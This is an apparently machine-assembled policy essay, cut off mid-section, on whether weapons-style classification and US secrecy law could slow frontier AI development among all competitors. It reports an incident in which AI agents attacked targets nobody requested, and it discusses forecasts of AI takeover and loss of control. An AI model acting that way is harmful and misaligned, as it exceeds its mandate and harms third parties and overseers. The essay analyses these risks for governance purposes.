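# Keeping Knowledge from Adversaries and Keeping It from All Competitors in AI Restraint

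## Who classification keeps out, and what AI acceleration changes

Governments classify information by marking it as secret and limiting it to authorised people. They do this mainly for military and intelligence matters, such as weapon designs, war plans and the identities of spies. Classification separates people who may know a secret from people who may not, and governments that use it assume the knowledge is safe and useful with the first group.

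Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that AI systems are gaining capability faster than anyone is learning to control them. If they are right, an insight that helps to build a stronger system is dangerous whoever applies it, whether that is a hostile state, an allied laboratory, a domestic rival, a well-meaning company or the people who had the insight. Weapons secrecy is the obvious model for holding such an insight back because states have decades of practice at it, but whether the model fits depends on whom one wants to keep out.

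### How classification sorts people

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lays down rules for ordinary US classification. An official may classify information only if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The level of secrecy follows the harm: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. (Nuclear weapons information has a legal category of its own, Restricted Data, and is secret from its creation unless the government declassifies it.)

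A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. First, an agency must grant them a clearance, which is an official finding that they are trustworthy enough to be eligible. They must then sign a nondisclosure agreement. Finally, they must have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. An engineer who works on submarine reactors, even with a Top Secret clearance, has no need to know about agents in a foreign ministry, and whoever holds that file is supposed to refuse her.

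The order allows an agency to share classified information with a foreign government in accordance with statute or the President's direction, or with the consent of the agency where the information originated. Allies can therefore receive particular secrets by agreement, while other states remain excluded.

The order also directs agency heads to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions. Their computer systems must, as far as practicable, make authorised use easier. In an emergency that threatens lives, an agency head may even disclose a secret to someone who is not eligible to have it. These provisions would make no sense if the aim were to keep the knowledge unused. A state that classifies a method of jamming radar wants its own pilots, and perhaps its allies' pilots, to use it, but doesn't want the people operating the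 radar to learn about it.

### Why speed itself might do harm

Frontier developers, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, are organisations that build AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. Acceleration means that more capable AI arrives too early for safety work to keep up. The same system might do no harm if the same people built it some years later, because by then they would know how to make it do what they intend.

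The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), calls that last difficulty the control problem and describes one way speed makes it worse. If laboratories publish more of their code and scientific results, work on capabilities speeds up. Safety research gains less from the extra openness, because safety researchers would probably have published most of their findings anyway, so it falls behind. Institutions and habits of cooperation also have less time to mature. Bostrom did not think the effect was large, because he expected a little more openness to change the overall pace only modestly. He also saw benefits in speed. People alive today would have a better chance of enjoying what AI brings, and a superintelligent system that worked as intended might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

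In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, argued for slowing down and gave two reasons for his alarm. First, he wrote that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its own successors, a process that could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei fears the same behaviour in more capable agents, which he thinks could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months.

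That forecast is a judgement, and readers may reasonably discount it. The incident is better evidence here because no enemy took part. A commercial laboratory lost control of its own agents, and Amodei reports milder incidents of the same kind at Anthropic. Faster progress might be harmful in this way whoever makes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents an economic model in which every firm's research adds to a shared risk of disaster.

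Slowing down helps only if someone can use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers now need to study. He believes an extra year or two before systems reach critical levels of capability would be very valuable today. Someone who doubts that more time for safety research would make AI safer has much less reason to fear acceleration, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

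### Why a careful developer may race anyway

A developer who believes speed is dangerous may still find it hard to stop, as an example in Bostrom's 2017 paper shows. In the example, an AI system is fully functional but needs six more months of work to make it safe. A team two years ahead of everyone else can take the six months, but a team whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind would lose its lead, and possibly its influence over what happens next. If there are enough rivals near the front, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The careful team may conclude that stopping would only let a less careful team win.

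Anthropic's strategy contains a version of this problem, as its chief executive admits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can move its competitors towards safer practice by example, and that it has more influence when it is ahead, but he adds that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two players chose between safe and unsafe development. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so neither player knew when it would end. The experiment tested whether players respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their standing in the race. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe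 option. A two-player game differs greatly from a company with investors and a safety department, but the result is consistent with Bostrom's example.

Governments may be no more cautious. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials unwilling to lag behind a rival could come to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Racing is also likely to increase secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate that risk.

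Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the general argument for racing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) According to that argument, if one's opponent is racing, most of the danger of a race already exists, so joining in adds only slightly to it and greatly reduces the chance that the opponent gains a decisive advantage. Their first reply is that no opponent is certain to race, and that racing oneself makes this more likely by persuading the other side that it has to. They also think that a country that holds back has additional ways of stopping an opponent that does not. They say they are uncertain, but on their own table of costs and benefits, racing is the better choice only if the other side races too, so the decision depends largely on what each side believes about the other.

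### The view that the lead matters more

Many people think that who leads in AI matters more than how fast the field moves overall. They argue that a trusted developer or country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful and can set terms for those behind it. On this view, if everyone slows down evenly, or only the careful slow down, someone worse may gain the advantage.

Part of the reasoning comes from Bostrom, who argues that a large lead gives the front team enough slack to use safety measures that take time or reduce performance, and that a close race removes this slack. Amodei wants to slow the frontier while preserving the lead. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He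 therefore backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary.

The lead view depends on the leader actually using its lead for safety and being able to keep the lead while doing so. It also depends on agreement about who deserves trust, at least among those whose cooperation it requires. The same commentary quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development of AI and preserve American hegemony. Someone who holds the lead view can accept that description and still prefer an American lead. They will then want the familiar kind of secrecy, which keeps knowledge within their own side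 and away from the rival.

### Three hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) provides an older vocabulary for separating these worries. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, and catalogues the types. Three of them matter here.

An enemy hazard exists where, "by obtaining information our enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger" and so more of a threat. Weapons classification addresses this hazard, which can even give a country a reason to slow its own research. Suppose weapons come in generations, and no country can keep secret much more than one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's. A country that is already far ahead then gains little by inventing the next weapon early, because the secret will leak and both sides will end up with more destructive arsenals. Bostrom thinks it might be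 a mistake of this kind for a country with overwhelming conventional strength to rush to build the fission bomb well before any enemy could have. Even in this argument for slowing research, all the harm comes through the enemy.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that "some competitor of ours will become stronger, thereby weakening our competitive position". It can arise without anyone intending harm. In Bostrom's example, a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more. Firms guard against this hazard through trade secrecy, using nondisclosure agreements, physical security and pay that discourages staff from leaving. Classification has a different purpose, and the US classification order forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition.

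Acceleration belongs under what Bostrom calls development hazard, in which progress in some field leads to new capabilities "which can produce negative consequences (independently of any particular extant competitive context)". His main illustration is physics before the Second World War. Many physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery, and their basic research laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. He admits that the boundary with the other hazards is somewhat vague. By his test, a hazard is an enemy or competitiveness hazard if the harm would come from a rival gaining relative to us, and a development hazard if the technology would be likely to cause a severe accident or would lend itself to abuse by all sorts of people.

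The same discovery can pass the test for different reasons. Take a technique that halves the cost of training an AI system. An American official may fear that China will get it, and the company that found it may fear losing market share. A researcher at the company may fear that her employer will soon use it to train a system that nobody there can control. All three would want the technique kept secret, but only the researcher would also want the company not to use it.

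Most careful thinking about what AI researchers should publish has started from the official's fear that adversaries will misuse it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks whether a given publication would help attackers more than defenders, considering whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they could apply it, and whether a good defence exists. Its framework covers deliberate misuse. It leaves out structural risks such as military instability, and it expressly leaves out incautious use of technology, although an appendix suggests that the analysis is relevant to such cases.

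### Knowledge of methods and knowledge of position

The content of a secret matters, as does who learns it. A secret can be knowledge of methods (how to build a more capable system) or knowledge of position (how far along a competitor is).

An example of the first would be a new algorithm for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. A competitor who obtained the algorithm could use it to build a better model. A real example of the second is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It gives OpenAI's internal scores for how well its models predict text, in this case the company's own computer code. Lower scores are better, and they had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for a recent model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals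 internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets. The scores contain no instructions for reaching 0.76, but Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI, usually by agreement among developers.

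The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, draws a similar line between technical information about AI development, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. It summarises Bostrom as saying that openness about strategy is probably beneficial, while openness about technique may intensify a race in the long run. Bostrom himself was less sure about openness about capabilities, which he listed as "possibly" among the kinds that tighten competition. *Information Hazards in AI Races* gives a reason for this doubt. It finds that rivals may relax if they learn they are far apart, but may start cutting corners if they learn they are level.

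The two kinds of knowledge are also linked. Bostrom noted in 2009 that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to replicate it. Pachocki reported that the model at 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A rival who reads that still has to find the technique, but now has a number to aim at and a better argument for funding the attempt.

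## Where the logic of classification fails when every developer is a risk

The official, the company and the researcher each fear a different set of users. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory discovers how to train AI models with a third of the computing power they needed before. A domestic rival, a laboratory in an allied country and a hostile state's laboratory would all like to have the method. Any of the four laboratories would use it to build a stronger system sooner.

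The official counts one of the four uses as harmful because he fears only the hostile state, and classification can prevent that use. The company counts three, because any of the other laboratories might overtake it, and a trade secret can prevent all three for as long as it lasts. The researcher counts all four because she fears acceleration. Even if the company keeps the method from every outsider, she still counts one harmful use, the company's own.

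Classification suits the official's problem because of six assumptions about secrets and the people who hold them. In the researcher's problem, all six are open to doubt, some more than others, but most can reasonably be defended.

### Some recipients are safe

A government can give its own pilots a secret way of jamming radar because the harm it fears comes from the enemy. A recipient's good intentions are much less reassuring when the harm is an accident with a system nobody can control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* separates this danger from the older arms-race dangers of being overtaken by a rival and starting a war. Winning the race keeps a country from being overtaken but doesn't protect it from losing control of what it has built, and an AI system that escaped might end up in the dominant position the winner wanted.

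*Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe that a race makes more likely: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls the AI, a preventive war, disruptions that build up until societies collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Only misuse depends mainly on the character of the person in charge. The others could result even from a race that the more trustworthy side wins.

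Even if every developer is a risk, some are more cautious, and so less dangerous, than others. A method is likely to do less harm if it reaches a laboratory with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster than if it reaches one with a 20 per cent chance. Security clearance has always allowed for some risk, and American officials who grant it ask whether a person is "an acceptable security risk".

Some people are also safe to tell because they can't build anything. An inspector or a university researcher without a large computing cluster can do little harm with a training method unless they pass it on. Secrets about misuse also have safe recipients. If someone finds a way to make a model help design a pathogen, the model's developer needs to know so it can block it, and vaccine researchers may need to know too. The assumption is weakest for a method like the one in the example, which is useful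 mainly to people who will build with it.

### Clearance finds the dangerous ones

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set the criteria for US clearances. Officials use them to weigh a person's loyalty, honesty, discretion, judgement and reliability under thirteen headings, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. None concerns willingness to race. Such a heading would make no sense for most classified work, because the government wants cleared people to use the knowledge.

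The guidelines would give officials no reason to refuse an engineer who was desperate to train the largest model in the world if she had no debts, criminal record or foreign ties. A colleague who wanted to help a Chinese university make its models safer might have more trouble, because the guidelines treat a foreign connection as a concern if it creates a conflict between a person's duty to protect information and a desire to help foreigners by providing it.

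A better test could look for signs of recklessness in AI development, perhaps broken safety commitments or a record of skipping evaluations. Officials already judge allegiance by negative signs, such as support for acts against the United States, because under the guidelines "There is no positive test for allegiance". The new test would probably be an improvement, but willingness to race depends on circumstances as well as character. In the experimental race game, players who fell behind became more likely to choose the unsafe option. Another limit is that agencies clear individuals, while a company's executives and investors may decide whether to start a large training run.

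Clearance would still help keep out spies. It might also identify people who can keep a promise, which would be valuable if they promised not to use a method. Currently, cleared people promise only not to disclose it.

### Need to know limits the harm

Most employees of the laboratory in the example don't need to know the new method to do their jobs. Those who need it most are the people who will plan the next training run. A need-to-know rule would therefore give the method to the people whose work the researcher fears and withhold it from almost everyone else.

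Secrecy may also shut out people who would object. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay about secrecy inside the US government, describes how President Truman and other senior decision-makers did not know the size of the American nuclear stockpile as it grew. Later, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found problems with plans to strike first at Soviet forces. Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out those plans, did not disclose its intelligence capabilities, so it could dismiss the analysis with too much confidence. Similar secrecy in an AI company might leave its board, its safety staff and any outside evaluators without the information they need to argue against using a new method.

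The rule does make leaks less likely. Spies and recruiters have fewer targets if ten people know a method than if a thousand do, and other laboratories will probably get it later. The Cold War essay accepts this benefit and recommends clear limits on what is secret, compartments that follow small objectives, and full information for the people who make the overall plans. A developer could go further and count safety evaluation as a need while making the builders justify theirs. But that would change the rule's purpose, because someone would have to decide whether the work ought to happen at all.

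### The holder does no harm by using the secret

A government that classifies a weapon design does not usually regard its own arsenal as the danger. But when an AI developer discovers a training method, its own use of that method may do more than anyone else's to bring dangerous systems closer, at least if it is already ahead.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the four laboratories, at their present pace, will build a system nobody can control after 24, 27, 33 and 36 months. Suppose also that each triples its training compute every year, so a method that cuts the compute required to a third saves a laboratory twelve months. The table gives the number of months until each laboratory builds such a system.

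| Who uses the method | Discoverer | Domestic rival | Allied laboratory | Hostile state's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 27 | 33 | 36 |
| All four | 12 | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| All except the hostile laboratory | 12 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| The discoverer only | 12 | 27 | 33 | 36 |
| The hostile laboratory only | 24 | 27 | 33 | 24 |

Classification aims to keep the method from the hostile laboratory and let the others use it. By the official's standard it succeeds, because the discoverer's lead over the hostile state grows from 12 months to 24. But the first uncontrollable system arrives after 12 months instead of 24, just as it would if the discoverer had published the method or kept it from everyone else. The date depends on whether the discoverer uses the method, so secrecy doesn't change it. If only the hostile laboratory had the method, the first such system would still arrive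 after 24 months, but the discoverer would have lost its lead and might no longer be willing to wait.

According to *Against racing to AGI*, the racing view gives a country two priorities: to avoid slowing its own AI development, and to slow its competitors'. Classifying the training method and using it at home serves both.

Secrecy can also hide what the holder is doing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 interviewees gave a clear view of what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep the models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Participants suggested that internal use could speed up a company's own research. The sample is small and the answers are predictions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outsiders know particularly little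 about systems that companies use only internally, though it accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. In the economic model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such concealment gives firms an incentive to break an agreement on pacing, because a firm whose progress stays hidden for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Keeping the method from the other three laboratories may still do a lot of good, because the number of dangerous systems matters as well as the date of the first one. By month 24, one laboratory will have built such a system if only the discoverer has the method, and all four will have built one if everybody has it. If each system carries an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, secrecy lowers the total risk from about 19 per cent to 5 per cent. Someone who fears acceleration should care about that reduction,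 even though secrecy doesn't remove the risk from the discoverer's own system.

A larger lead can also give the discoverer time for safety work. If it alone uses the method, it is 15 months ahead of its domestic rival instead of 3. After 12 months, it could pause just short of building the dangerous system, spend a year on safety and still finish 3 months ahead. The system would then arrive no earlier than if nobody had found the method, and the discoverer would have had a year to study a system almost as capable.

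Bostrom argues for such slack partly because developers may be unable to invent or install some part of a control mechanism until the rest of the system is highly developed. And if safe AI ran a hundred times slower than unsafe AI, only a laboratory with a comfortable lead could choose it without falling behind. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model of technological races that also favours a large lead, and argues that spies are likely to shrink such a lead. People who care about AI safety might therefore want to oppose espionage even if they don't mind which laboratory wins.

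The time is valuable only if the discoverer uses it this way. The discoverer could instead spend its 15 months training a still stronger system, and a rule about who may read a document gives it no reason to stop. Secrecy prevents all four harmful uses only if the holder can't or won't use the method, as when a researcher without a computing cluster keeps an idea to herself. Bostrom also mentions a response that doesn't require secrecy, investing less in discovering certain kinds of information.

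### What leaks do to the leader's advantage

The leader's time also depends on how long its secrets last. Bostrom gives the example of a country that can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, and supposes that leaks may speed up as the technological gap widens. Some invented dates show how this could affect the leader's advantage.

Suppose the leader introduces a new generation of weapons every four years, and the enemy acquires the previous generation each time. After twelve years both sides have advanced three generations, and the leader is still one ahead. If the leader introduces a new generation every two years instead, both sides advance six generations in the same period. The leader is still only one ahead, and any war between them is likely to be more destructive. The lead has also shrunk from four years to two, because the enemy acquires each generation when the leader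 introduces the next.

Bostrom adds that the leader may eventually run out of improvements. He suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to the limit for a weapon of deterrence. Once a leader reaches such a limit, everyone else can catch up. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible may therefore do best to advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead.

A developer that wants to pause for safety needs a time lead over its rivals. Suppose that, in the four-laboratory example, the domestic rival learns the method in month 18, when the discoverer is halfway through its year of safety work. The rival was nine months from a dangerous system and the method saves twelve months, so it could build one with its next training run. The discoverer would then have to choose between finishing its safety work and staying ahead.

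Leaks of this kind are plausible. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law can keep specific information from being disclosed, but that researchers who change jobs still take methods, general insights and practical skill with them. It also cites a 2023 security breach that exposed details of OpenAI's internal AI development. Trying to keep a secret may also help rivals. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and invest more in exploring it.

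The argument about generations may not fully carry over to AI. Bostrom offers the one-generation limit as a possibility, without evidence that secrets generally behave this way. He also describes a leader that expects all its discoveries to leak eventually but hopes to make new ones quickly enough to stay a few steps ahead. He notes elsewhere that copying an idea takes time and effort even if its originator publishes it. A laboratory that obtains the training method also still needs chips and data, so a discoverer with far more of both can lose the secret and keep much of its lead.

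How much this matters therefore depends on how fast knowledge leaks. A careful discoverer has time it can use if leaks are slow, but if they are fast, hurrying will mostly make everyone else hurry too.

### Sharing with allies strengthens the defence

If an ally learns how to jam a common enemy's radar, both countries are safer. But an allied laboratory that learns the training method will build an uncontrollable system in 21 months instead of 33, adding another place where an accident could happen and another competitor close to the leaders.

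A larger group of competitors also finds it harder to agree on restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a related result from an economic model, where adding laboratories makes each one race harder. An ally with poor security may also accidentally leak the method.

Allies can still reduce the danger if they combine their efforts. Bostrom suggests that a large coalition with a sizeable lead in technology or computing power might be able to accept safety measures that reduce performance. The discoverer could offer the method to the allied laboratory on condition that it joins a slowdown or gives up its separate project, which would leave fewer laboratories racing. A single national project would apply the same idea within one country. Allies can also help each other find and block misuse, and the ordinary case for sharing secrets remains strong there.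 But if the aim is to slow AI development, friendly intentions aren't enough, and sharing a training method helps only when the ally accepts limits in return.

### Safety knowledge can travel without capability knowledge

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main enemy, basic designs for Permissive Action Links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation and do not make a bomb more powerful. Both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

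AI safety research is often harder to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models behave as people want, but Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that search engines, recommendation systems and machine translation also use human feedback to improve. Truthfulness raises the same problem, since a model can become more truthful simply by getting more facts right, which makes it more useful for almost everything. The paper suggests that safety researchers aim at honesty and calibration instead. (A calibrated model is confident only to the degree that it tends to be right.)

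Safety work may speed up AI development even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers can use advances in safety to make a system more suitable for release. A company that has held back a badly behaved model could start selling it once someone publishes a fix, and might spend the income on training its next model.

To solve this problem, an official would have to examine what each piece of research makes possible, because releasing everything with "safety" in the title could also release work on capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes several ways capabilities work gets labeled as safety research. People may assume that research is about safety because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Companies may want to look responsible, and grant applicants have a reason to describe their work in terms funders like.

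Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of doing safety research with a rival. The research could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. The official in the example would worry most about what the rival gains or learns. The researcher would worry most about capabilities advancing worldwide, even if her country did the research alone. Bucknall and colleagues also say that the effect on capabilities could be a reason not to pursue some projects at all.

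Bucknall and colleagues find some areas where separation looks feasible. A method for verifying how much compute a developer used in a training run probably does nothing to improve the model. Shared protocols mostly record what the parties already know. Even verification carries risks, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and weaknesses. They consider shared infrastructure and evaluations more difficult. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may involve information that governments have good reason to protect.

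Withholding capability knowledge could hold back safety research. *Against racing to AGI* presents this argument as part of the case for racing, which it opposes. Findings from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems may eventually do safety research themselves, so researchers may need the most capable AI available. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to advanced models, but a weaker reason to tell them how to train such models with a third of the compute, since they could often do their research without knowing that.

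### Which assumptions fail and which only weaken

Four of the assumptions are weaker here but still partly hold. Secrets about misuse still have safe recipients, and some people who can't build frontier systems are also safe to tell. Sharing secrets only with people who need to know them still makes leaks less likely, and allies can still help if they accept limits. Some safety knowledge, especially about verification, can circulate without making AI much more capable. Together, these points make a fair case for using secrecy to delay less careful developers.

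The assumption that security clearance identifies dangerous people fails when the danger comes from developers racing each other, because the official criteria don't include this. A new test might partly fill this gap, but it would have to cover organisations as well as individuals and predict how they would behave after falling behind.

Classification also assumes that the holder does no harm by using the secret. That assumption fails outright here, and choosing more carefully who may read the secret would not help, because the discoverer in the example already knows the method. To prevent the remaining harmful use, somebody would have to limit what the discoverer may build.

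## Whom secrecy law can keep out

Suppose the laboratory with the new training method belongs to an American company that paid for the research itself and has no government contract. Someone who fears acceleration would ask whether American secrecy law could stop the company from using the method or sharing it with an American rival.

| Law | When it applies | Can it keep the method from a US rival? | Can it stop the company using the method? |
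|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act (secrecy rules) | The information concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear power | No | No |
| Executive order on classification | The government owns or controls the information, or had someone produce it | Only if the method becomes government information | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The company has applied for a patent | Yes | No |
| Export controls | Controlled technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national | No | No |

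The company can avoid the one clear "yes" by not applying for a patent. (Antitrust law sometimes limits what competitors may tell each other, but its purpose is to protect competition.)

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. In *Secrecy in Three Acts*, the historian Galison (2010) writes that the original bill had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which guaranteed that basic nuclear science would reach libraries and journals. During the hearings, a section on the "control" of information replaced it. The final act created the category of Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about making or using nuclear weapons, nuclear fuel and nuclear power.

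Such data is secret from its creation, even if it comes from someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Lawyers call this rule the "born secret" doctrine, although the phrase is not in the 1946 act. Galison points out that a scientist at a private laboratory with no public money could go to prison for publishing her own results if she had reason to believe that this would injure the United States.

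This law covers few subjects, although it looks like the best model for an AI secret because it is the only one of the four that makes a private person's idea secret without any official decision. The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which come from the 1954 revision of the act, limit Restricted Data to the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. These categories do not include methods for training AI models.

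Congress could add training methods to the list, but the criminal provisions would still be poorly suited to addressing the fear of acceleration. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section makes it a crime to disclose such data to "any individual or person", which includes Americans. However, the speaker must intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either. The maximum prison sentence is life with such intent and ten years without it.

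The company could therefore tell its American rival without committing this crime, unless it had reason to expect such a use. James Newman, who had been counsel to the Senate's atomic energy committee, complained in the 1940s that the law made scientists judge the loyalty, patriotism and discretion of everyone they talked to. American listeners mattered because they might pass the information to a foreign power. The phrase "utilized to injure" more naturally describes a hostile use than an accident, though a prosecutor might argue that a rival who builds an uncontrollable system also injures the United States.

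People inside the nuclear system face a broader ban, found two sections after *Receipt of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code. It prohibits current and former government employees, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees from knowingly giving Restricted Data to anyone who lacks authorisation, whether or not they expect any injury. The maximum penalty is only a $12,500 fine. Such a ban could keep a training method from a loyal American competitor, but only until the government authorised the competitor to have it.

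### Nuclear law favours recipients who can build

The 1946 act shut out even Britain, an ally in the wartime bomb project. Congress made the first exception in *Public Law 235* (1951), which let some Restricted Data go to other nations if the President made a determination. It widened the exceptions in 1954 and 1958.

The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* section sets the present terms. The President may authorise sharing civil nuclear information under a formal agreement. Countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence may also receive what they need for defence planning, training and judging an enemy's nuclear capabilities. To exchange information that would improve its weapons, such a country must already have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". This condition makes sense if the fear is that more countries will get the bomb, because a country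 that already has it adds little to that danger. But when the concern is faster AI progress, the most advanced recipient is among the most worrying, because it could use a new training method soonest.

A more promising provision, from 1994, allows the United States to share Restricted Data to verify a treaty or to account for nuclear weapons and material. The President must find that sharing the data serves the security of both countries and carries no unreasonable risk. The recipient doesn't have to be a partner in mutual defence, so a former enemy could qualify. AI developers who wanted to check each other's compliance with a slowdown would need a similar exception.

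The 1954 act also opened civil nuclear secrets to American companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) sets out how a company applies. For most Confidential information, the company need only show a potential use for the data in its business, but for Secret information it must show an actual need. Permits don't cover Top Secret information or weapon designs. Foreign corporations and individuals who are not US citizens can't apply. Each employee who sees the data needs a separate authorisation, which normally follows an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

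The rules for isotope separation, the process that enriches uranium, are stricter. An applicant must generally show that it has the technical, managerial and financial capacity to help build or run an enrichment plant or make the equipment, or that it could use centrifuges in its business. Firms that supply professional services to such a company can also qualify. A permit holder must license its resulting inventions to the United States at reasonable royalties, and to other domestic and foreign persons if the Department of Energy requests it. An equivalent system for AI would give the training method to the companies best able to build with it and might require them to share their improvements.

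This is deliberate, as the U.S. Code lists strengthening "free competition in private enterprise" among the purposes of atomic energy policy, subject to national defence. Under its *Policy of Commission* section, officials should also encourage the spread of scientific and technical information where this is consistent with security, because science and industry need a free exchange of ideas and criticism.

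The law's treatment of patents had a similar purpose. In a case Galison describes, Consolidated Engineering held patents on an instrument that could distinguish two forms of uranium. The government made and used the instrument without a licence, and the company sued. In 1955 the court ruled that the company could recover nothing, because the instrument was part of the production of fissionable material and the 1946 act gave patent holders no rights over such use. The government had overridden a private owner's rights so that it could freely use an invention that was not secret.

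Nuclear law limits what people may do with their knowledge by controlling equipment and material. An American company that knows how to build a reactor still needs a licence before it builds one, and it may not make a bomb at all. Unlike the secrecy rules, these controls work even against a company that discovered everything for itself.

### Secrets that belong to the government

The ordinary classification system covers more subjects. But the Obama executive order that governs it applies only to information that the US government owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it. The company in the example did its own research with its own money, so an official can't simply classify its training method as Secret.

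If the company had instead developed the method under a defence contract, an official could classify it. That would keep it from most of the rival's staff, though perhaps not from a cleared team working on the same government project.

The company could still use the method for the government, but only with cleared staff on approved computers, which could delay a large training run by months. That delay would be a side effect, because the order's test concerns damage from unauthorised disclosure. An official who believed the method would be dangerous in authorised hands could not classify it for that reason.

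### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions that the government did not pay for. When a patent application might reveal something harmful to national security, the Patent Office lets defence agencies inspect it. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. An applicant who wilfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years and may lose the right to a patent.

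An order of this kind could stop the company from telling its American rival, because it bans disclosure to anyone without permission, whatever their nationality. To issue one, an agency has to believe that disclosure would harm national security, but it doesn't have to name an enemy who would do the harm. Officials who came to see domestic acceleration as a security threat could perhaps use the act without amending it, though this would be a new use and the company might challenge it.

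Even so, companies could easily avoid the act. A company that sells access to an AI model doesn't reveal how it trained the model, so it can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent. The act offers little reason to apply. Inventors can claim compensation for damage from a secrecy order, but holders of the nuclear access permits described above must give up that claim for inventions that result from their access.

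A secrecy order also doesn't forbid the applicant to use the invention privately. Needing permission to explain the method to more engineers might slow the company down, but the team that discovered it could keep training models with it.

### Foreign nationals and American rivals

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

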